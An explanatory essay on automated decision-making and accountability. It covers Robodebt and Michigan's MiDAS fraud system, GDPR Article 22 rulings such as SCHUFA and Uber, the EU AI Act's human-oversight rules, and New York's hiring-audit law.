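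The Commission considered it clear by the start of 2017 that the scheme was unfair, cruel and probably illegal, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. The Commission also found that Alan Tudge, who became Minister for Human Services in 2016, abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Both men rejected the findings against them.

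External checks did not stop the scheme. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but each ruling decided only one person's case, and the department kept using the method. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2017), who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that poor usability and transparency had affected the quality of decisions. Yet the Ombudsman also called the system "capable of accurately calculating the debt", as Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) noted. That was true if recipients entered their real fortnightly earnings, but not if the system used averaged income instead. The Royal Commission later found that deception involving the Department of Social Services had influenced the Ombudsman's report.

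### The settlements and the missing law

The class action began in November 2019. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and Morrison apologised as prime minister, according to an overview by the financial regulator APRA (2024). In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of about A$112 million.

The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new allegation of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or recklessly ignored the possibility, and that they foresaw or recklessly disregarded the harm. Two claimants moved to reopen the settlement in 2024, but the misfeasance claim never went to trial. On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach set aside the old orders and approved a further payment of up to A$548.5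 million: A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs, and up to A$60 million for working out who should receive what.

About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily. Most can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment of their losses. The administrators expect to finish the individual claims by the end of July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme stopped.

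The Royal Commission also recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. People affected would have a clear way to seek a review, departments would explain in plain language how their systems worked, and outside experts could examine the rules and algorithms. A separate body would monitor and audit the systems. The government agreed in 2023 to consider such a framework, Brookes reported in *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform*. It held a consultation between November 2024 and January 2025, which the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) describes. In July 2026 it gave the Attorney-General the task of developing the framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

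No such law existed by 7 September 2026, when independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that it would make transparency, human oversight and rights of review mandatory.

Australia has adopted two narrower measures. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells departments that a system making administrative decisions under legislation needs express legal authority. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act will also have a new transparency duty for automated decisions, according to MinterEllison (2026). Requiring express authority would have made officials address the question avoided in the 2015 proposal. But Parliament could have authorised averaging, and the debt in the example would then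 have been lawful but still wrong.

### Michigan treats silence as fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed if-then rules, called logic trees, that the agency supplied. The software flagged a discrepancy, sent the claimant a questionnaire, decided whether there had been fraud, issued the notices and started collecting the money.

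Some investigations began with a former employer's objection, and others with a comparison between benefits and wages, which MiDAS averaged over a 13-week quarter. A dissenting judge in a 2023 appeal, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), gives the example of a woman who claims benefits in January and earns $1,300 in a new job in March. MiDAS would attribute $100 to each week of the quarter, so she would appear to have been working while she claimed, the same error that Robodebt made over a longer period.

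The questionnaire asked whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information, without using the word "fraud", but the software ignored the answer "No". The result depended on a second question, which asked why the claimant had felt entitled to benefits and offered eight possible answers. Choosing "I needed the money" produced a finding of intentional fraud, as did failing to reply in time, usually within ten days. The US Department of Labor found that most of the fraud findings were made because claimants had not replied.

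People had many innocent reasons for not responding. MiDAS searched back six years, so many of the people it accused had long since stopped claiming benefits. It sent letters to old addresses or posted notices in online accounts that people no longer had much reason to open. Thousands of letters came back undelivered, and the agency did not follow them up.

The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, plus interest at 1 per cent a month. In the dissenting judge's example, $400 of benefits becomes a demand for $3,232 after four years. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff, faced a demand to repay $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. She had periodically deleted the agency's emails, and she discovered the amount on her credit report while preparing for bankruptcy.

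### When a person took part

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the cases nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency had reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
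|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70 per cent. The better-known figure of 93 per cent comes from an earlier review, in which 20,965 of 22,427 automatic findings proved wrong, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). If the 40,195 cases in the table include all of those, the agency reversed about 74 per cent of the rest.

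In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that the person had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. The percentages therefore measure false accusations of fraud, not false debts. Even for people who had been overpaid, a false accusation mattered because it brought a penalty that could be much larger than the debt.

Investigators may not explain all of the difference between the 85 and 44 per cent error rates, because the agency did not refer cases to them at random and the two groups may have differed from the start. Almost half of the investigators' accusations were still wrong.

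According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's halfway report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency had reversed 6,872 findings that involved staff by May 2017. In 72 per cent of them, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. Staff, like the software, had wrongly assumed that claimants earned their wages evenly across the quarter. They also used the same logic trees as the software, so a claimant who had not replied was found guilty whether a program or an employee applied the rule.

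The records also did not reliably show who had decided a case. MiDAS put the word "batch" beside any stage of a case that it had changed automatically. An employee had opened three fraud cases against Kristen Mendyk, but "batch" appeared beside the decisions, which took seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's witness still testified that an examiner had decided them. In Michelle Davison's file, employees' names appeared beside every entry but one. An inspector would probably conclude that a person had decided Davison's case and a machine had decided Mendyk's, but neither woman had answered the questionnaire, and the rules required a finding of fraud against both.

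Two contractors cited this limited human involvement in their defense in court. FAST Enterprises had configured the software, and CSG Government Solutions had advised the agency and managed the project. They argued that human examiners had decided most of the plaintiffs' cases, so automatic decisions had not injured those plaintiffs. Judge David Lawson let the case proceed because the logic trees had dictated the result whether or not an examiner made the decision, and because the complaint also concerned inadequate notice.

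Michigan has since prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The law's effect depends on what "solely" means, as with Ofqual's ban on AI as the sole marker. If an investigator's involvement is enough to satisfy the law, it could have permitted many of the 22,589 findings in the second row of the table.

### How the errors built up

When a program closed a case at night, there was no examiner who might have had to defend a wrongful accusation in front of the person accused. The file contained no reasons that a colleague could question, and the agency's notices did not explain why it thought a mistake was deliberate. According to the dissenting judge, claimants who appealed arrived at their hearings without the agency's information, because MiDAS was inaccessible and there were no paper copies. An appeal judge could overturn the finding but had little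 way of learning what had gone wrong in the system.

This left complaints as the main way for errors to come to light, and few people complained. In Michigan, people appealed only about 7 per cent of the fraud cases from the period (4,955, against 62,784 that were not appealed). In some 44,000 cases, people with good grounds never appealed, which was a larger problem there than the one Huq worries about, that undeserving people will win appeals. State auditors found that more than 90 per cent of calls to the number on the notices went unanswered.

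Even a successful appeal corrected only one case. Michigan Public (2015) describes a man named Patterson who hired an attorney with $2,000 he had set aside for taxes, and won because there was no evidence of fraud. Steve Gray, an advocate with the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Project, noticed the pattern when he saw "case after case after case" soon after the new system arrived. In Australia, the Commonwealth Ombudsman received 331 complaints about the scheme in the five months to March 2017, compared with 20,000 notices a week. The Royal Commission later recommended publishing the tribunal's significant rulings on social security, which would let one person's successful argument help others.

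Each decision also became an input to the next and was treated as settled. An averaged wage created an apparent overpayment, and an unanswered questionnaire then led to a finding of fraud. That finding set the penalty and barred the person from further benefits, and an unpaid penalty led to interest, seized tax refunds and wage deductions. The agency's accounts could make the system look successful, since its penalty fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service (2017).

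The cost of delay grows faster than the number of errors. Suppose a system makes *n* decisions a week, a share *e* of them are wrong, and nobody corrects any until week *T*. The number of people then living under a wrong decision is

W = neT

but the total time they have spent under it is approximately

H = neT²/2

because the earliest victims have waited the full *T* weeks and the latest have hardly waited at all. With 1,000 decisions a week, of which 20 per cent are wrong, ten weeks produce 2,000 wrong decisions and 10,000 person-weeks of harm. A hundred weeks produce 20,000 wrong decisions and a million person-weeks. Ten times the delay does a hundred times the harm, and that is before adding interest. An expiry date on each decision would limit how long any one error could last, but neither system had one.

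Errors also become harder to correct as evidence disappears. In Michigan, the agency could properly correct an averaged wage only if the employer reported what the person had earned in particular weeks years earlier. Employers often did not cooperate, and in those cases the agency reversed the finding. It did not finish reviewing 22 months of cases until August 2017, two years after the automatic findings stopped, and it began refunding $20.8 million.

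Some victims had also run out of time to sue. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, to people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). The $20 million settlement, which won final approval in January 2024, covered about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), compared with nearly 50,000 in the fraud review.

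### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn could leave nobody responsible for the harm they do. We normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. But a machine that learns can change its own rules while in use, until neither its maker nor its operator can predict its behavior. It would then be unfair to blame them and pointless to blame the machine. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

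The rules in Robodebt and MiDAS did not change by themselves, and anyone who understood Robodebt's income averaging could predict whom it would wrong. Australian officials had legal advice about the problem before the scheme began. In Michigan, according to the dissenting judge, the agency's policy chief, Stephen Geskey, advised its director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, to abolish the logic tree, and she refused. When the Department of Labor objected to automatic findings, both defended the practice.

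These were accountability gaps, in which people were responsible for the harm but claimants could not make them explain or repair it. Responsibility was spread among many people. In Michigan, FAST said it had only followed the agency's instructions, and CSG said it had never had the power to set policy. A majority of the appeals court granted Moffett-Massey and Geskey immunity in 2023. The judges thought the system was indefensible as policy, but they found no earlier case that clearly prohibited the questionnaires and notices as used against the remaining plaintiffs. The parties had also presented no evidence linking the two officials to the unanswered telephones and undelivered letters.

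In Australia, Justice Beach thought that proving misfeasance against individual officials would have carried risks, but that holding the Commonwealth liable for their conduct would have been "smooth sailing". This supports making an institution answerable without first proving an official's state of mind. It is also quicker, since establishing what individuals had done took a Royal Commission and then an investigation by the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026), which began only in April 2025.

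Matthias's argument may apply better to an AI agent that reads a claimant's file and reaches a conclusion for reasons its developer could not have predicted. But somebody still chose to let the agent issue debts unattended, and could have foreseen that some would be wrong. Even if nobody were responsible for a particular error, whoever made that choice would be responsible for leaving nobody in a position to catch it.

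The phrase "moral crumple zone", which Susienka took from Yeung, comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator who takes the blame to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it rather than the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

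Her idea fits these cases only in part. The Royal Commission directed its criticism at ministers and senior officials, and recommended that the benefits agency listen more to its frontline staff. In Michigan, the agency reassigned its director, the Associated Press (2017) reported. For years, though, the consequences fell on the claimants, who did not operate the systems. Both systems treated a person's failure to respond as that person's fault, even when the letter had gone to the wrong address.

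The contractors' defence in Michigan is closer to what Elish describes, because they presented junior examiners as the people who had decided. CSG had recommended that examiners review the system's proposed decisions, so an examiner's name would have appeared on every decision. But under its plan, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the system, though not to agree with it. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

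## European data law: when a human's part in a decision counts

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions in which people have no real part. An examiner's name on a decision, as CSG planned for Michigan, would not be enough in Europe to show that the examiner had made it. Courts and regulators have begun to work out what counts as a real part.

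### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). An organisation can therefore break it even if nobody objects, although the wording suggests a right that people have to claim. When an exception lifts the ban, the right to human intervention protects people.

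Under three exceptions, an organisation may leave a decision to a machine: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must guarantee these rights and require sound statistical methods and precautions against error and discrimination. Further limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

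Under guidelines that Europe's data protection regulators adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the ban in Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, such as having an employee press a key, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. If an employee routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises the guidelines as requiring human intervention that is more than symbolic and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should also consider all the relevant data, and the organisation should record how far people take part and at what stage.

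A regulator can check a reviewer's authority by reading a job description, but it is much harder to establish whether the reviewer influences decisions. A reviewer who agrees with the machine in 98 of 100 cases may have ignored the files, or may have studied every one and found the machine was usually right.

*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper by the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, proposes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is operating by itself and supervise it accordingly. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but often followed the tool. The paper offers no legal interpretation, and its presumption would sometimes be unfair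 to a careful reviewer who agreed with the machine. That mistake would mean some extra checking for the organisation, but trusting a reviewer who merely follows the machine leaves people with no check at all.

The GDPR also requires organisations to show that they process personal data lawfully. A court can therefore expect an employer or a bank to produce evidence of what its reviewer did. Australia's Robodebt scheme instead put the burden of proof on welfare recipients.

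### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* began when a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA scores people by calculating how likely they are to repay, based on how others with similar characteristics have behaved. OQ asked what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and a rough description of its method but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

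OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

The CJEU read Article 22 as setting three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. The effects were significant because lenders relied strongly on the score. The German court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient, so the score itself already counted as the decision.

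The judges wanted to prevent companies from avoiding Article 22 by dividing the work between them. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its method, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally do not know the method.

Under this solution, a regulator does not have to answer the hardest question, which is what the bank's employee was thinking. The court placed the decision at an earlier point, before any employee was involved, and relied on how often a low score led to a refusal, which a regulator can measure. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the result depends on a finding of fact about how lenders behaved, so a score that lenders relied on less heavily might not count as a decision.

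Suppose two banks each refuse 96 out of 100 applicants with low scores. At one bank, an officer reads the applicants' payslips and usually finds that the score was right. At the other, software refuses them and an officer signs the letters. Because the refusal rates are the same, the score would probably count as the decision at both banks under the ruling. That disregards the first officer's review, but it is reasonable for the applicants, who need to know how SCHUFA arrived at the score in either case. It is more awkward for SCHUFA, because the legal status of its scores depends on how its customers use them, and it cannot see their files.

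The ruling made SCHUFA's scoring unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied. The German court doubted that Germany's statute on credit scoring was an adequate legal basis, because it regulates how companies use a score, not how an agency creates one. The CJEU warned that a national law authorising scoring must still comply with the GDPR's general rules on lawful processing.

The same reasoning could apply to credentials. If a company marks language tests by machine and universities reject every applicant below a fixed score, the company may be making an automated decision about each applicant, even if an admissions officer later signs the rejection. The reasoning could also apply to a background check like the one that made Catherine Taylor lose her housing assistance. In both cases, the duty to explain and correct a mistake would fall on the organisation that made it rather than on each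 organisation that relied on it.

### Uber: two reviewers and little evidence of review

SCHUFA's calculation involved no people, but Uber said that two employees had examined each of the decisions its drivers challenged in Amsterdam. The company had told four drivers that it was closing their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber's software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to examine facts besides the software's findings.

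In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation. The two employees had to agree before an account could be closed, and the court considered this "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the ruling for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The decisions were therefore solely automated, and Uber had broken Article 22.

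The remaining driver's case differed because Uber had held a personal interview, which nobody disputed, before closing the account. The judges thought this made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. Uber's message to that driver also described the conduct it objected to, whereas the other three messages gave no details.

The lower court accepted a description of how Uber generally reviewed cases, while the appeal court looked for signs that the same procedure had affected these particular cases. The appeal court's approach is better suited to exposing rubber-stamping, in which a person approves a machine's output without judging it. Names in a file prove little, as Michelle Davison's case in Michigan showed. Adding a second employee does not help much either if both read the same software report and follow the same protocol.

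An interview is more convincing evidence of human review than a signature because the driver can testify to it. But it shows only that somebody listened, and a reviewer could reach a careful judgment from trip records without speaking to the driver. Under the appeal court's approach, a company whose reviewers work from records needs to keep notes of what they examined and why they agreed. An interview would prove much less if an AI agent conducted it, as one did in the Philippine recruitment experiment.

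The drivers won their appeal, but in October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the ruling and owed €584,000 in penalty payments, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

A separate complaint led to a much larger penalty. In 2020 the French human rights association La Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch regulator took charge because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824.99 million, according to the CNIL's notice *Automated decisions* (2026). It found that no human intervened at all when Uber temporarily blocked drivers on suspicion of fraud, or when it blocked them temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. Even a temporary block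 affected drivers significantly, because they could not earn money from the app while it lasted.

The Dutch regulator's fine against Uber is the second-largest under the GDPR so far, Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber said it would appeal. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says its policies include human review and a chance for drivers to dispute decisions, according to Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026).

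The French notice does not list permanent closures for fraud, the kind of decision that Uber's two employees had taken part in. The fine is therefore for decisions made with no human involvement. That is easier to prove than token involvement, yet the fine still came six years after the first complaint. So far the Amsterdam ruling is the better guide to how a court might treat a reviewer who was present but did little.

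A further Dutch case concerns decisions so small and frequent that nobody could review each one. The foundation Stichting WIE International has sued Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries, including the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. It argues in a summary of its claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, that Uber breaks Article 22 when its software sets a driver's pay for a trip and chooses which driver to offer it to. The foundation cites a preliminary estimate by the consultancy Oxera that 48 per cent of drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. If the court accepts the claimant's figures, it will have to decide whether to measure the effect of each decision separately or of all of them together. One badly paid trip hardly seems a significant effect, so if the court measures each decision separately,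 Article 22 would not protect drivers whose income the software reduces in small enough steps.

### What an organisation must explain

People can rarely contest a decision without knowing how an organisation reached it, so the GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The CJEU considered what that phrase means in a dispute over a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator had refused a customer because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit as insufficient. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained the assessment properly. The court that had to enforce the ruling then asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to do in practice.

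According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible.

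In an invented example, the operator accepts customers who score at least 50. Everyone starts with 40 points, gains 5 for each year at their current address and loses 20 for an unpaid bill. A customer with three years at the address and one unpaid bill scores 35. A useful explanation would be that, without the bill, the customer would have scored 55 and been accepted. If the bill belongs to someone with the same name, the customer then knows which record to correct. A real system may combine hundreds of factors, and few people could work out such an explanation from its code.

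Companies often reply that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, as SCHUFA did, and Uber in Amsterdam. The CJEU requires a company that makes this claim to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law may not give trade secrets a blanket exemption from disclosure. The Amsterdam judges had also rejected a complete refusal, and required the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to disclose the factors behind decisions and their weights in aggregate form, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons.

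The Amsterdam court held that people have a right to information about a decision's logic only if the decision is solely automated and has significant effects. This could reward token human review, because an organisation that adds a reviewer may escape both the ban and the duty to explain. The person affected then loses the information that might have shown the reviewer contributed nothing.

Metikoš criticises the court's reading and prefers that of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 upheld a request about a decision that was not fully automated. He concedes that the regulation's wording is unclear enough to support either reading. The Austrian one makes Article 22 easier to enforce, because people could obtain the explanation first and argue about the reviewer afterwards. The EU's later AI Act partly fills the gap. For most of the uses it classes as high-risk, Article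 86 lets people ask what role the AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them, even if a person made the final decision.

### Article 14 of the AI Act: being able to step in

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong), interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

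Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the two kinds of involvement to a gate and a switch. A human in the loop is a gate, because the system issues no decision unless that person acts. A human on the loop is a switch, because the system decides by itself but the person can stop or change its decisions. A system that gives someone ten minutes to object and then goes ahead has only a switch. Many lawyers read Article 22 as requiring a gate, whereas Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 requires a switch and someone prepared and able to use it.

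A company could therefore comply with Article 14 and still break Article 22. Suppose an AI agent rejects job applicants and sends the letters while a trained manager watches a dashboard and can stop it at any time. The manager may be the kind of overseer Article 14 requires. But if the manager does not consider an applicant before the letter goes out, the agent alone has rejected that applicant, and the company needs one of the exceptions in Article 22.

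A compulsory signature isn't enough either. On Baum and Laux's definition, anyone who must sign is in the loop, however routinely they do it, because the decision cannot take effect without their signature. But under the regulators' guidelines on Article 22, a decision that someone signs without influencing it is still solely automated. Baum and Laux accept that the right position in the process is not sufficient, and that the person also needs information, ability and authority.

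The European Commission took a similar view in its draft guidelines on classifying systems as high-risk, on which it consulted until June 2026. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that, under the draft, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class if the reviewer cannot overturn its output in practice. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, objects that regulators can see whether a company appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether the overseer can override the system.

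Annex III lists the uses that the Act treats as high-risk. Those in education and employment cover much of school and working life.

| Area | Uses listed as high-risk |
|---|---|
| Education and training | Deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions; evaluating learning outcomes; assessing what level of education someone should receive; detecting cheating in tests |
| Employment | Targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates; deciding on terms of work, promotion or dismissal; allocating tasks according to behaviour or personal traits; monitoring and evaluating performance |

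A system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, that is, use personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their performance or reliability. Most software that ranks applicants would therefore remain high-risk.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database, the Act comes much closer to requiring human approval before action. Article 14(5) forbids deployers to act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second person's check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

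The most useful part of this rule is that the checkers must work separately. If each checker misses 20 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 4 per cent. If the second checker sees the first one's approval and always follows it, together they still miss 20 per cent. In practice, the miss rate falls between these figures, because similar faces are likely to deceive both checkers. Uber's rule that two employees had to agree would give little protection if one of them followed the other.

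The Act also requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified each match, which Michigan's records did not reliably do. However, a name in a log does not show that the person looked at the face.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet to education or employment. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Bauer adds that duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will start on 2 August 2028. In February 2025 the Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people harmed by high-risk systems get evidence. Until December 2027, someone who suspects that a machine alone rejected their job application must rely mainly on the GDPR.

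### Rewording Article 22, and the British alternative

The postponement came from a package of changes to digital law that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the amending regulation as the part of the package specific to AI. A separate proposal in the package would reword Article 22 to list the circumstances in which an organisation may make automated decisions, instead of describing a right not to be subject to them. Those circumstances would be the same three exceptions.

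The proposal's biggest practical change would be to the contract exception. At present an organisation must show that automating the decision is necessary for the contract. Under the regulators' guidelines, it is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work equally well, so an applicant can argue that a loan officer could have decided instead. The Commission's wording would apply the exception whether or not a person could have made the decision. Lenders would gain certainty and have less reason to employ someone merely to sign refusals. But applicants would lose their main argument that a person should have decided in the first place, and would have to rely on asking for human intervention afterwards. Huq's doubts about who appeals and whether appeals reduce error would then apply to many more decisions.

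Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act puts into law roughly what European regulators had said in guidelines, but it does not define "meaningful". Organisations therefore depend heavily on guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data regulator. Ministers can also make regulations that specify when human involvement does or does not count, and they could use that power to set a demanding standard or to approve a token one.

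The British test also has milder consequences. An organisation can generally automate a decision that uses no sensitive data if it tells the person, lets them make representations and contest the decision, and provides human intervention on request. An organisation in the EU that cannot show real human involvement has broken the law unless an exception applies, whereas a British one mainly has to provide these safeguards. This weakens the protection against automated decisions, but it also gives organisations less reason to pretend that a person decided.

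### Recruitment in 2027

Recruitment will be a test of how European regulators apply Article 22 to human reviewers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has chosen recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027. In these yearly actions, participating regulators each examine the chosen subject in their own country and then pool their findings.

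Employers can usually show that a person chose the successful candidate, but it is harder to show that a person rejected the others. Suppose software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications, interviews five people and hires one. The recruiter used judgment in choosing among the 20, but nobody assessed the other 480. The ranking determined their outcome, much as a low SCHUFA score determined the outcome of a loan application. If the court's reasoning about credit scores extends to rankings, the employer made 480 solely automated decisions and needs an exception for them.

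Article 22 restricts an employer who lets software decide which applications deserve to be read, but not one who stops reading after the first 100, because no machine has evaluated the rest. This holds even if, as an employer might argue, no recruiter could read 500 applications properly and many went unread before the software arrived. To find out whether software chose which applications were read, a regulator has to examine the rejected applicants' files, including when anyone first opened them.

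## American hiring laws: from counting audits to proving that a person decided

States and cities have written most of the American rules on hiring software. One of the earliest is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. It covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion, but leaves employers to determine whether it applies to them. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the year before its use. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

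For each sex and ethnic group, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool advances 200 of 500 men and 120 of 400 women, the selection rates are 40 and 30 per cent, and the impact ratio for women is 0.75. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination. Under Local Law 144, the employer must publish the ratio but may keep using the tool. The law does not require anyone to read an application before rejecting it, and the role of human judgement in the decision affects only whether the law applies.

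### How a New York employer can exempt itself

Local Law 144 applies only if an employer uses a tool's output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, interpreted this phrase narrowly. Its rules cover an employer that relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence, including conclusions a person reached.

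An employer that gives a software score a weight of 40 per cent, and an interview and a work sample 30 per cent each, needs an audit. If it reduces the score's weight to 32 per cent and raises the others to 34 per cent each, it no longer needs one, although the score will still decide many close contests. Most recruiters do not use fixed weights. They form an impression from a score and a CV, and the employer can sincerely believe that the impression mattered more than the score. An employer that considers itself exempt does not have to tell anyone or give its reasons.

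For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. These low counts don't establish mass disobedience, because a missing audit may only mean that the employer uses no such tool or believes its recruiters keep enough discretion. The researchers called this situation null compliance because an outsider cannot tell a lawful absence from an unlawful one.

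The count of 18 posted audits is consistent with almost any rate of compliance, because the rate depends on how many of the 391 employers the law covered. Assuming that only covered employers posted audits, 4.6 per cent complied if the law covered all of them, 46 per cent if it covered one in ten, and 92 per cent if it covered one in twenty.

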